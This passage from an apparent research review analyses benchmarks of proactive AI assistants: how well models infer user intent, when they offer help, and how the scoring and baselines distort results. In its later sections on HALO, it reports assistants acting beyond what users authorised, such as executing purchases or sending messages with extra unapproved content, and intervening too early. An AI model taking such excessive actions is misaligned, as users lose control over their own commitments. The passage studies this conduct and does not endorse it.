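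A low cosine score doesn't always mean a bad prediction. Yan and colleagues took 100 cases in which a model had found the boundaries of an intention correctly and examined the lowest-scoring quarter by hand. Most of those descriptions were too general or left out details. Predicting "order a coffee" when the user wants a latte without ice would be an error of this kind, but it could still lead to a useful offer if the user can fill in the rest. By contrast, "book the Friday flight" and "cancel the Friday flight" would probably score high because they share most of their words. Kong and colleagues criticise cosine scoring because it measures whether two sentences are related, not whether they would have the same effect.

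### Recognising what the user is doing now

GUIDE tests whether a model can infer a user's intent from 32 frames of a short clip. Its 67.5 hours of think-aloud recordings cover 120 sessions in which novices worked on 40 open-ended tasks in ten programs. Three people did each task, so the recordings show different ways of reaching the same result.

| Task | Guessing | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the user's behaviour state, from nine | 11% | 44.6% |
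| Choose the user's intent, from four | 25% | 71.4% |
| Choose the help the user needs, from four | 25% | 55.0% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest on all three tasks. The behaviour states include planning, exploring options, debugging and frustration. Models often mistook frustration and debugging for purposeful work or exploration. An assistant that makes this mistake might suggest a new colour scheme when the user needs help finding the colour menu.

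When Yang and colleagues then told the models the correct behaviour state and intent, Claude's score for choosing the right help rose from 55.0% to 82.8%, and InternVideo2.5's rose from 23.7%, about chance level, to 73.9%. Nearly all of InternVideo2.5's gain came from being told the intent, since the behaviour state alone raised its score only to 29.2%.

GUIDE takes these gains as evidence that an assistant needs a structured understanding of its user. The gains may also come from matching words in the stated intent to words in the answer options. A model told that the user wants to create a progress bar can ignore the video and pick the option that mentions one. This likely explains at least part of InternVideo2.5's gain, since that model could hardly use the video. Testing it with the intent but no video would show how large that part is. In real use, the assistant would also have to infer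 the intent itself, and even Claude chose the wrong one in 29% of clips.

### Finding intents in a mixed stream

Each GUIDE clip comes from one person working on one task, but ordinary screen activity mixes several tasks with aimless browsing. PIRA-Bench tests whether models can separate these activities. It has 100 sequences of phone and computer screenshots, averaging about 32 screenshots each, and pairs each sequence with three user profiles. A sequence may alternate between lecture notes and a chat about dinner, with irrelevant screens in between. Some sequences contain no intent.

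The model lists every intent it infers. Three people annotated each sequence, and Chai and colleagues kept an intent as correct if at least two of them named it. A language model then matches the predicted list to the reference list, which gives an F1 score for each sequence that contains intents. For empty sequences, the benchmark counts the average number of invented intents, FPS, and converts it into a factor between 0 and 1:

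FPS<sub>norm</sub> = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + FPS))

The final score is the average F1 multiplied by this factor. Readers can also invert the formula to calculate how many intents each system invented from its published factor.

| | Precision | Recall | Invented intents per empty sequence (calculated) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.0% | 83.4% | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with task memory | 50.5% | 84.5% | 2.6 | 24.0 |
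| Seed-1.8 with task memory | 51.8% | 72.7% | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| People | 98.8% | 89.7% | 0.04 | 90.4 |

GPT-5.2 found nearly as many of the real intents as people did, but it also invented eight for each sequence that had none, while people invented about one for every 25 such sequences. The logarithm makes this gap look much smaller, with a factor of 0.31 for GPT-5.2 and 0.96 for people.

The task memory is a list of intents that the user has started or suspended. At each screenshot, the model can add an intent, return to one, revise one or do nothing, and it deletes any that the user seems to have abandoned. The memory raised the final scores of all four models tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro invented 2.3 intents per empty sequence with it, compared with 1.8 without it.

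Irrelevant screenshots cause most of the errors. When Chai and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.2's precision with the task memory rose from 50.5% to 92.2%, while its recall hardly changed. The model could interpret the relevant screenshots, but it also inferred intents from irrelevant ones that didn't show any.

The benchmark also uses profiles to determine which suggestions are correct. For the same housing search, an assistant is supposed to suggest expensive property to a wealthy user and cheap rentals to a student. Those may be the best guesses, but the student could be helping a parent look for a house. When the reference answer comes from observers who see the same profile, a model gets credit for sharing their assumptions.

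Act2Intention instead places the boundaries between intents at app switches. Its recording app prompted participants to describe their intention whenever they switched apps, and it ended the segment at the next switch. The flight trace would become five segments, each with its own description, although the user may have had one purpose throughout. After training, two small models found the segment boundaries with 100% accuracy, up from 6% and 12%, but they may have learned little more than to start a new segment at each change of app. PIRA-Bench lets one intent draw on screenshots that are far apart, which suits the flight trace better.

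### Predicting intent from a person's habits

An assistant could also predict what the user wants before they do anything on the screen. FingerTip 20K tests this with data from 95 Android users in mainland China, who recorded 21,437 episodes in 506 apps. Each user took part for a month. Before recording an episode, they wrote what they intended to do in one sentence and chose the type of place they were in. Then they did the task.

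In the main test, the model receives the user's profile, the time, the type of place and up to 20 recent intents, but no screenshots. GPT-4.1 predicted the intent correctly 7.2% of the time, and Qwen-QVQ-Max, the best untrained model, 12.8%. Twenty people who had not contributed to the data were correct 30.3% of the time on 400 episodes. The small Qwen model reached 26.0% after training on 16,000 episodes from the same users. Given the size of the human sample, people's true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 35%, so the trained model may be about as good as a stranger given the same information.

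Every model did better when it also received the first few screenshots of the episode, since the first one usually shows which app the user has opened. But by then the user has already started the task, so the assistant can save them less work.

People scored 94% F1 on the PIRA-Bench sequences with intents but only 30% on FingerTip 20K. One reason is that the PIRA-Bench screenshots contain much more information. The other is that FingerTip 20K's users wrote down what they wanted themselves, while PIRA-Bench's reference answers are what other observers inferred. The human score on PIRA-Bench therefore measures how well observers agree with each other, and they can all agree that the person in the flight trace wants a cheaper fare when that person wants something else.

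A correct prediction in FingerTip 20K may still be of little use. The participants were about to act on the recorded intents themselves, and nobody asked whether they wanted help. For example, an assistant that correctly predicts that someone is about to watch videos in bed may have nothing useful to offer.

Act2Intention also tests whether a model can predict a person's next intention from their habits. The model receives the person's earlier intentions, the time and a written summary of their behaviour. Of the dataset's 72,511 intentions across 52 apps, only 13,149 (18%) come from real users, of whom there were 90. Language models wrote the rest, and a software agent carried them out on simulated phones. However, all the test data comes from real users.

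The best untrained model, Qwen-max, predicted the right category of intention 48.5% of the time. Training raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 37.8% to 54.2%. On ten users not in the training data, the trained Llama scored 43.6% and the untrained one 37.5%. The gain from training was therefore nearly two thirds smaller for new users, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the habits of particular people.

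Yan and colleagues also had an agent carry out the predicted intentions. It completed the user's task in 22.7% of cases, compared with 47.6% when it received the true intention. Wrong predictions made the agent fail about half of the tasks it could have completed.

### What longer history and memory add

ProAgentBench offers the clearest comparison of how much each kind of extra evidence helps. When choosing their five-minute window, Tang and colleagues found that intent accuracy rises with the length of the recent history but gains little beyond five minutes. This is an average over all requests, most of which relate to something the user did recently, so older activity may still help with some requests. Ana's message, for example, was an hour old, and a ten-minute log contains it only because it was still visible in the chat.

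Two other methods reach much further back, into the user's earlier requests. The simpler one, retrieval, works as follows:

1. The system writes each past record as a short text with the application, the window title and the kind of help the user wanted.
2. An embedding model turns each text into a vector.
3. At a new moment, the system makes a vector from the current application and window title.
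4. It finds the five earlier records with the highest cosine similarity.
5. It adds those records to the model's prompt as examples.

The other method uses a knowledge graph, which stores links between applications, words in window titles and kinds of help:

1. For each application, the system counts how often users needed help and what share of those requests fell into each category.
2. It calculates similar shares for up to five informative words from each window title.
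3. At a new moment, it looks up the current application and averages the shares for the words in the title.
4. It drops rare categories, those below 5% for the application or 10% for the title words.
5. It adds the remaining shares to the prompt as a sentence, for example that 45% of past requests in this application concerned programming and 30% were knowledge questions.

Average intent accuracy was 31.2% without memory, 33.2% with retrieval and 39.6% with the knowledge graph. One likely reason retrieval helped less than the graph is that it supplied only five records, which is a small sample. If 45% of a person's requests in a code editor concern programming, the five retrieved records might include one such request or four. The graph summarises all the records, so its percentages are more stable.

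The graph may have helped mainly by giving the model information about which answers are common. Always answering "information lookup" would score about 35%, which is better than the models did with retrieval and less than five points below their score with the graph. A useful control would be a program that picks the most frequent category for the current application without a language model. If it also scored close to 40%, the language model would be adding almost nothing to the counts. It is also unclear whether the graph's shares are calculated separately for each user. Tang and colleagues describe keeping each user's history separate, but the published formulas count records by application and not by user.

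The form of the history can matter more than its length. In Act2Intention, a trained Qwen model predicted the right category 50.0% of the time from a list of past intentions, but only 8.5% of the time when it was trained on and given descriptions of individual actions instead. The action records were very long, and most clicks are weak evidence of what a person will want next. Lengthening the list from 10 past intentions to 40 raised a trained Llama model's accuracy only from 48.6% to 50.6%.

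### When several offers would be equally welcome

Most of these scores are based on one right answer for each moment, or a short list of them. The person planning the Lisbon trip might accept a fare comparison, a new dentist's appointment or a draft message to Ana. If a benchmark records one of these three at random as correct, an assistant that always makes a welcome offer would score only 33% on average. With k equally welcome offers, it would average 1/k.

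A suggestion can be useful even if it doesn't match what the user did next. The user may write to Ana first and still be pleased to see the fares. Low scores on FingerTip 20K and ProAgentBench therefore show that models rarely predict the user's next request, but not that users would reject most of their suggestions.

Kong and colleagues respond to this objection by accepting up to three answers per case. Six language models proposed intentions for each situation, another model grouped the 30 proposals and kept the three with the most support, and human experts reviewed the results. The 3,660 test cases average about 1.7 accepted intentions each. Scores are still low. A small Qwen model trained for the task succeeded in 19.2% of cases, OpenAI's o1 in 15.7% and GPT-5 in 7.4%. So the single-answer rule is not the only reason models do badly, although this benchmark is also strict in requiring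 the executable task to match. The accepted answers also come from language models, so a good answer that none of them proposed counts as an error.

PIRA-Bench accepts any number of intents, provided that two of three annotators name each one. This works well for obvious intents and badly for unusual ones. If each annotator independently has a probability q of naming an intent, it enters the reference set with probability

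3q² − 2q³

An intent that 80% of annotators would name is included in the reference set 90% of the time, compared with 22% for an intent that 30% would name. When an intent is left out, a model that proposes it loses precision. An assistant is most useful when it notices something that other people would miss, and this inclusion rule tends to exclude those cases.

Another approach is to test only behaviour regular enough to make the right offer clear. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues annotated 215 routines from about 20,000 long-term phone records. If someone checks the train times every weekday at 17:30, few offers would suit that moment as well as showing them the times. But such a test leaves out one-off needs like the clash between the flight and the dentist.

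People can also judge each offer after the assistant has made it, as the annotators did for ProactiveBench. This method needs no list of correct answers, so an unexpected but welcome offer gets full credit. But it only measures whether an offer is acceptable, which is a weaker requirement than understanding the user. An assistant that offers to summarise every long page might get many approvals without inferring anything about the reader.

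In a recording study like FingerTip 20K, the app could show participants the model's suggestion after they had written down their intent, and ask whether they would have accepted it. Researchers could then measure how often the model's prediction matches the written intent, and how often participants would accept a suggestion even when the prediction is wrong.

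## The gap between timing accuracy and intent accuracy

In ProAgentBench, models seem better at judging when to help than at identifying the help a user wants, and Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Without training or worked examples, the best timing accuracy is 64.4%, from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the best intent accuracy is 37.1%, from Qwen3-VL-Plus. These percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the timing question has two possible answers and the intent question has 16.

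### Correcting for what a guess would score

A fairer measure is how much of the distance from a simple guess to a perfect score the model covers:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Skill is 0 for a model that does no better than the baseline guess and 1 for a perfect model. The baseline accuracy is 50% for timing and 35.1% for intent, which is the share of requests that are for information lookup.

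| Model | Timing accuracy | Intent accuracy | Timing skill | Intent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 36.5% | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 36.3% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 32.3% | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 28.4% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 37.1% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 35.3% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

After the correction, the best timing score is still well above the best intent score, at 0.29 against 0.03. For some models, the gap nearly disappears. Qwen3-VL-Plus is 16 percentage points more accurate on timing than on intent, but its corrected scores are both close to zero. Llama and GPT-4o-mini would have done better on intent by answering "information lookup" every time. Asking the models to reason first lowered intent accuracy for four of the six, and the highest intent accuracy with any prompt was 38.2%.

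The size of the gap depends on the choice of baseline. Picking one of the 16 categories at random would be right 6% of the time, and guessing each category as often as it occurs would be right 19% of the time. An intent accuracy of 37.1% gives a skill of 0.33 against the first baseline and 0.22 against the second. Timing skill stays at 0.29 because all three ways of guessing score 50% on an evenly split yes-or-no test. Measured against picking at random, the best model is slightly better at intent than at timing.

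The 35.1% baseline is the right one for judging whether a model is useful, because a developer could count the categories in a few weeks of logs, and a model that can't beat that count adds nothing. It is a harsh test of how much the untrained models understand, since nobody told them which categories were common, so the easier baselines have some merit for that purpose.

The 35.1% share for lookups also describes the whole dataset, and the test events may have a different mix. If lookups made up 30% of the test events, the best intent skill would be 0.10, and at 40% it would be slightly negative, both well below 0.29. The labels are a more serious problem, because information lookup and knowledge questions overlap and together account for 55.5% of requests. A model assigned the categories, so part of each score measures agreement with how that model separates the two.

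On other data, judging when to help can also be harder than choosing what help to offer. In GUIDE, the best model judged correctly whether the user needed help in 69.8% of clips, but always answering "yes" would score 66%. The best score for choosing the help from four options was 55.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. As a share of the possible improvement over these baselines, that is a skill of 0.11 for timing and 0.40 for content. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Yang and colleagues found best at choosing the help, detected only 9% of the needs. Multiple choice makes the content question easier, but the result is still evidence against a general rule that "when" is easier than "how".

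### How often an offer is right on both counts

A user benefits only if the assistant gets both decisions right. In ProAgentBench, 60.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's offers come at a moment of need, and the model names the right category 36.5% of the time. If its accuracy about the category is the same for needs it notices and needs it misses, the share of offers that are both needed and of the right kind is

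0.608 × 0.365 = 0.22

or about two offers in nine. The assumption may be wrong. An error message on the screen, for example, makes it easier to see both that the user needs help and what kind. The possible range is limited, however, because DeepSeek-V3.2 misses only 19% of needs. If every correct category belongs to a need it noticed, the share rises to 27%. If as many as possible belong to needs it missed, the share falls to 13%.

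Suppose there are 1,000 test moments and the user needs help in half of them. A program that offered to look something up at every moment would make 176 offers (18%) that were both needed and of the right kind. DeepSeek-V3.2 would make 667 offers, of which 148 would meet both conditions. The model would therefore make 305 fewer bad offers than the program, but also 28 fewer good ones.

On an ordinary day, users need help at fewer moments. With the same error rates, about one offer in eight would be right in both timing and category if the user needed help at 25.3% of moments, and about one in 36 if the user needed it at 5%. An offer in the right category can still fail, for example by looking up the wrong thing. However, the calculation counts every offer in the wrong category as a failure, even though the user may welcome it.

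### What a model learns from real logs

The Llama-3.1-8B models that Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on 741 real or synthetic examples give some evidence about the cause of the gap.

| Training data | Timing accuracy | Intent accuracy | Timing skill | Intent skill | Offers right on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 32.3% | 0.15 | −0.04 | 18% |
| Synthetic | 62.1% | 34.8% | 0.24 | about 0 | 20% |
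| Real | 74.0% | 42.1% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 30% |

The last column again assumes independence. Real examples helped with both decisions, and the trained model made better offers than DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The trained model's precision of 71.2% and recall of 87.4% imply that it intervened at roughly 35% to 42% of the moments when users needed no help, somewhat less often than the 47% estimated from its accuracy and F1 score alone.

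Training on real data widened the gap from 25 to 32 percentage points, and from 0.19 to 0.37 in skill. The logs must have contained information about timing that the untrained model did not use. Part of the gain in timing may come from requests arriving in bursts and from how the dataset defines need, which help a model predict when to intervene but not what the user wants.

The gain in intent accuracy is harder to interpret. Llama started below the 35.1% baseline, so it could have gained nearly three of its ten points just by learning that lookups are common. It could have gained more points by learning which requests usually go with each application.

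After the same training on real data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.5% on timing, ten points behind Llama, but 41.8% on intent, almost the same as Llama. When training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the two models again differed by more than nine points on timing, but scored 40.5% and 40.2% on intent. Because the models differ so much on timing and so little on intent, the limit on intent accuracy probably lies outside the models.

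That limit could come from the information in the logs, the quality of the labels or the number of examples. If the 741 examples followed the overall mix of requests, at most nine concerned translation and at most three concerned calculation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that intent accuracy would stay near 42% with more data.

### Finding the problem or choosing the action

ProAgentBench gives a model one score for naming the kind of help to offer. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into finding the user's problem and acting on it. Its benchmark, PROBE, has 1,000 invented cases based on real professional profiles. Each case contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, with one problem hidden among them.

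In PROBE, the model has to list the documents that reveal the problem, describe the problem, choose one of about 25 actions, and fill in details such as an email's recipient. Only one action counts as correct. For example, if the right response to a missing document is to remind the employee responsible, escalating to management is wrong. Every case contains a problem that needs solving, so PROBE does not test timing. Pasternak and colleagues say that deciding when to act remains unsolved.

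The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A model gets half credit for finding the problem if it has the essentials right but some lesser detail wrong. It gets half credit for acting if it chooses the right action and supplies most of the critical details.

| | Finding the documents (F1) | Finding the problem | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
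| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Pasternak and colleagues also analysed the errors of five models. When a model failed to find the problem, it misidentified the root cause in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, and the person in 47% to 78%. When it found the problem but failed to act correctly, it chose the wrong action in only about 10% of cases. The rest of these failures came from missing or incorrect details.

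A model that understands the problem can thus usually choose the right action, even from a longer list than ProAgentBench's 16 categories. The failures come before that choice, when the model has to work out what is wrong, and after it, when the model has to supply the details. This fits GUIDE, where telling Claude the user's state and intent greatly improved its choice of help.

GPT-4.1-mini described the problem as well as GPT-5 did, although it found few of the relevant documents. It may have guessed the problem from the user's profile, which includes typical difficulties at work. Its score for acting was only half as high, probably because it could guess the problem without knowing whom to email. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero for finding the problem because its descriptions were too general, but it did about as well as GPT-4.1-mini at acting. An assistant can evidently do something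 useful without stating the problem precisely, and a benchmark that scored only intent would not show this.

### Missing evidence

Low intent accuracy in ProAgentBench could mean that the log lacks the information needed, that models draw poor conclusions from it, or that the scoring rejects good answers. The first explanation has the best support. Suppose a student has a French article open and is about to ask a chatbot for a translation. The five minutes before the request would look the same if the student wanted a summary or an explanation of one paragraph instead, so even a perfect observer could only choose the most likely of the three requests.

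*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares assistants that have the relevant history with assistants that don't. Its benchmark covers needs that arise long before the user can act on them, such as running out of oat milk days before passing a grocery store. Each scenario has four versions. The assistant should speak in one and stay silent in the other three, where the user has no opportunity to act, has already dealt with the need, or never had it.

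ContextAgent and ProMemAgent use the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. ContextAgent receives only the user's profile and the present moment, while ProMemAgent also retrieves ten earlier events from a memory. GPT-5.4 receives the whole history. The counts below correspond to the published percentages for 400 test cases. Of these cases, 100 warrant help and contain 123 separate needs.

| | Spoke when help was due (of 100) | Spoke when it was not (of 300) | Needs correctly addressed (of 123) |
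|---|---|---|---|
| ContextAgent, no history | 69 | 130 | 28 |
| ProMemAgent, ten past events | 73 | 13 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 91 | 72 | 95 |

The two small assistants spoke about equally often when help was needed. When they spoke, ContextAgent addressed at most 41% of the needs present, while ProMemAgent addressed at least 85%. The history is probably the main reason for this difference, although the two also had different training examples. GPT-5.4 addressed at least 83%, but it spoke in 24% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With the relevant evidence available, it was better at deciding what to say than when to speak.

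These scenarios are invented, and their writers made sure the history contained a clue to each need. A real log may not contain one. In FingerTip 20K, even people predicted the phone user's intent correctly only 30% of the time.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports high scores where the input is rich. The models read streams of text from work, lectures and daily life, in which a user might need help with an unfamiliar concept that someone has just mentioned. At a moment of need, a model got credit only if it spoke and its help matched the annotated need. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at 83.3% of these moments and correctly stayed silent at 78.3% of the others.

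DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.3% and 90.9% on the same two measures. In ProAgentBench it intervened at half of the moments when no help was needed, but here it was among the models that intervened least, so its timing depends heavily on the material and the prompt. The 32.3% doesn't separate cases where it stayed silent from cases where it offered the wrong help, because the measure scores the decisions about when to intervene and what to offer together.

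### Weak inference about the user

PROBE's documents contain everything the model needs, so missing evidence cannot explain the failures there. *TIDE* (2026) uses the same method to build 30 workspaces, each with four to six hidden problems, and tests whether a better procedure finds more of them. In a single pass through each workspace, GPT-5 mini scored 47.9% for describing the problems and 49.7% for resolving them. Both scores average answer quality over all the hidden problems, so overlooked problems lower them.

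The improved procedure has up to ten rounds. In each, the model receives a list of the problems it has already found and looks for others. It also has 20 templates that describe common kinds of problems and the evidence for them, such as two conflicting copies of a report shortly before a deadline. This procedure raised the scores to 67.6% and 76.5%. The documents were the same, so the model had earlier missed evidence or failed to connect it. More attempts alone did not help, since several independent runs scored only 27.2% for describing the problems.

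Part of the gain may be specific to the test. The templates come from solved cases generated by the same method as the test cases, so the model can also learn from them what kinds of problem to expect. The gains from ProAgentBench's knowledge graph have a similar weakness as evidence of better user modelling.

### Scores that reject good answers

Strict scoring makes intent accuracy look worse. Chai and colleagues say it is inherently difficult to create an objective answer key for unstated intents because human goals are subjective. In PROBE, three people worked on cases shortened to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), with all irrelevant documents removed. Even so, they averaged 0.71 for finding the problem and 0.67 for acting, and one of them scored only 0.46 for finding the problem. They probably lost some points through mistakes and others by giving reasonable answers that differed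 from the key.

It is less clear that strict scoring explains the gap between timing and intent accuracy, because accepting more answers would raise both the models' scores and the baseline. If ProAgentBench merged information lookup with knowledge questions, a program that always chose the merged category would be right 55.5% of the time. A model would then need about 68% accuracy to reach a skill of 0.29, the best timing score. Whether any model would reach that accuracy depends on how often it confuses the two categories, which the published accuracies do not show.

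Some of the "no need" labels are also doubtful, so finding out whether timing or intent is harder to judge would require scoring both more leniently.

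## Help that comes too early or goes too far

An assistant can identify the right kind of help and still err by offering it too soon or doing more than the user would allow. Suppose a user is planning a camping trip with friends. The user's household inventory shows no fuel for the stove, and their files include an instruction for the assistant to check with them before spending money. The table shows how two ways of helping would fare at three moments.

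| | Remind the user to buy fuel | Buy the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| The friends are still choosing a weekend | Too early | Too early and too much |
| The trip is in four days and there is no fuel | Right | Too much |
| The user has just bought fuel | No need | No need and too much |

Over-intervention therefore covers three errors that need different corrections. The assistant should drop an unneeded reminder, hold an early one until the friends have fixed a date, and replace the unauthorised purchase with a reminder. A test that scores only whether the assistant speaks would count an unneeded reminder and an early one as the same error. It would also give full credit for buying the fuel without permission four days before the trip, because that was a good time to speak.

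### How far an assistant can go

In HALO, Pei and colleagues sort everything an assistant can do into four action levels.

| Level | What the assistant does | In the camping example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Looks things up, or does nothing | Checks the inventory and stays silent |
| Remind | Draws attention to something without doing the task | Tells the user that there is no fuel |
| Prepare | Makes a draft or organises information, without any outside commitment | Drafts a payment to the shop |
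| Execute | Changes the user's commitments or affects the outside world | Pays the shop |

A higher level of help is not a better one, although some other benchmarks treat it as better. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), for example, tests assistants on video filmed from the user's viewpoint. It has two levels and calls acting on the user's behalf the advanced one.

Researchers also disagree about how to order the kinds of help. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* orders them by how much they disturb the user, so it ranks preparing below suggesting, because an assistant can gather material without disturbing anyone. HALO orders them by how far they commit the user, so it ranks preparing above reminding, because a draft payment is closer to a payment. These measures can conflict, as when an assistant makes a purchase overnight, which doesn't disturb the user but commits them completely.

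An early experiment suggests that how proactive an assistant is affects how much people trust it. In *Does It Affect You?* (2022), students worked with a tutoring robot that stayed silent, notified them, made suggestions or intervened. They trusted it least when it intervened. During the experiment, trust rose significantly only with suggestions, and it fell with interventions.

### How HALO separates timing from extent

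HALO's 400 scenarios belong to 50 invented people, whose lives cover ten domains such as travel, health and work. Each person has two scenarios for each of four types of need:

- **Dependency:** a future activity lacks something it requires, such as fuel for the stove.
- **Blockage:** an activity has started and cannot continue, for example because the campsite's booking page rejects the user's card.
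- **Risk:** something bad could happen but hasn't yet, such as a storm on the route.
- **Opportunity:** the user could gain something optional, such as a discount, and loses nothing by ignoring it.

A scenario has four to six events in apps such as email, calendar, chat and a wallet. To test a model at one point, the software resets the person's apps and files to their starting state and replays the events up to that point. The model can then search the apps, a database and text files any number of times. It finishes by choosing at most one action, which the software carries out.

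Pei and colleagues took two such points per scenario for each of ten models, which gave 8,000 responses. Twenty annotators judged them, and a single annotator judged all ten models' responses to a given scenario. The annotator first decided whether each response was acceptable, and could accept silence when restraint was right. If the annotator rejected a reminder, a preparation or an execution, they separately recorded whether it was premature or belated and whether it was insufficient or excessive. "Excessive" means the help went beyond what the evidence supported or the user had authorised.

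| Model | Silent | Executed | Premature | Excessive | Accepted | Spoke when waiting was right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.6% | 15.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 29.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% | 88% |
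| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 27.4% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 18.6% | 23.9% | 18.3% | 54.1% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 7.3% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 12.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% | 89% |

Acceptability ranged from 30.38% for GPT-OSS-20B to 72.88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 second highest at 69.75%. The top two models stayed silent in nearly a third of their responses, while seven of the other eight did so in 5% or less. Reminders were the most common response type for every model and made up 69% of all responses.

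The last column estimates something like a false-positive rate. It divides a model's premature responses by the sum of its premature responses and accepted silences. This assumes that annotators would have accepted silence wherever they called help premature. By this estimate, most of the models spoke at around 90% of the moments when they should have waited, and the two best at about 30%. Under the same assumption, a program that never intervened would have had about 30% of its responses accepted, roughly the same as GPT-OSS-20B.

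### What the rejections consist of

Annotators rejected 3,575 responses, or 45%. In 2,188 of these (61.2%), the help was premature, excessive or both. That share ranged from 44% to 80% across models, but it was above half for every type of need and in every domain.

Counts calculated from the published percentages show that 2,188 responses came too early, went too far, or both. Of these, 1,011 only came too early, 425 only went too far, and 752 did both. Acting too early was the more common error, found in 1,763 responses, or about four fifths of the total, while 1,177 went too far. Only 603 responses came too late, and only 218 were silences that the annotators considered wrong.

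Many of the responses labeled premature may belong under "no need". The prompt for creating scenarios asked for exactly one need in each, with every event contributing to it. Annotators can therefore only label help that comes before the need as premature, but in real life the same early signs often lead to nothing. The friends in the camping example might never agree on a weekend. HALO contains no such cases, so it can't measure how often models would offer help in them.

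The balance between early and late errors also depends on the scenario design. Every scenario had to include at least one point where help would be premature and one where it would be too late. With more late points, the models would have had more chances to be late. Still, the early help was not due to the instructions, which were to "intervene only when it is useful now" and which allowed silence as a valid answer.

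Acceptability was between 54% and 56% for all four types of need, but all ten models stayed silent more often for opportunities than for dependencies, on average in 13.6% of responses compared with 7.2%. Accepted silences contributed 10.7 percentage points to the score for opportunities and 5.3 to the score for dependencies, while accepted interventions contributed less for opportunities. Staying silent more often for opportunities is sensible, because missing an optional discount harms the user less than arriving without fuel.

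### When intervening more often helps

Pei and colleagues tested whether the model that intervenes less often in a pair does better, as it might if models intervene too often. They compared pairs of models at identical points in the scenarios, and the same annotator judged both.

| | Points compared | Change in interventions | Change in acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B | 201 | +27.4 points | +14.4 points |
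| From Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 623 | +28.9 points | −14.8 points |

Interventions increased by nearly the same amount in both pairs, but acceptability rose in the Qwen pair and fell in the Gemini pair. Much of the difference is probably due to how often the silences they replaced were acceptable. Over the whole test, annotators accepted 76% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's silences and 53% of Qwen3.5-9B's. Replacing Flash's silences with Pro's interventions gained 5.9 points from accepted help but lost 20.7 points from accepted silence. In the Qwen pair, wrong silences and insufficient help together fell by 17.9 points, while premature or excessive help rose by 6.0 points.

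The models in each pair differ in other ways. The larger Qwen model is also a newer version, and it may write better reminders. Still, the comparison shows that developers can't use a count of interventions to judge whether a model should speak more or less. Qwen3.8-27B was never wrongly silent, mainly because it was silent in only three of its 800 responses.

### Thin reminders and oversized executions

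Annotators rejected 991 interventions that they considered well timed. Their reasons depended on the action level. Of these interventions, 623 were reminders, of which 329 (52.8%) gave too little help, and 312 were executions, of which 238 (76.3%) went too far.

These percentages describe only responses that had already failed. The models executed something 1,287 times, so the 238 well-timed but excessive cases are 18% of executions. The 329 thin reminders are 6% of all reminders. The 18% excludes any executions that were both excessive and badly timed.

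Most of these failures seem avoidable. For 70% of the thin reminders, another model had written an acceptable reminder at the same point, and for 75% of the oversized executions, another model had found an acceptable reminder or preparation. In one household scenario, GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing a stuck panel but gave no usable contact for a repair. Gemini 3.8 Flash had found an instruction not to pry the panel open and a way to send for help, and annotators accepted its reminder.

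Reminders were generally better when the model had read something relevant first. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from models that had opened database records or file text at that point, compared with 40.8% of other reminders. The share that gave too little help was 5.2% in the first group and 15.5% in the second.

This difference arises partly because better models look things up more. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same point and adjusted for the model, the advantage shrank from 18 percentage points to about 9. The scenarios also favour looking things up, because the writers had to hide in a database or file at least one fact that mattered to the decision. In daily life, a quick look at the calendar will sometimes be enough.

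Reading also helps an assistant decide to say nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before its accepted silences and 14.7 before its accepted interventions. The developer would have to pay for this work even though the user wouldn't notice it.

Choosing a smaller action doesn't always fix excessive help, because the excess may be in the content. In one family scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Both models had read the restriction and both executed an action, so the action level doesn't record the difference between their messages.

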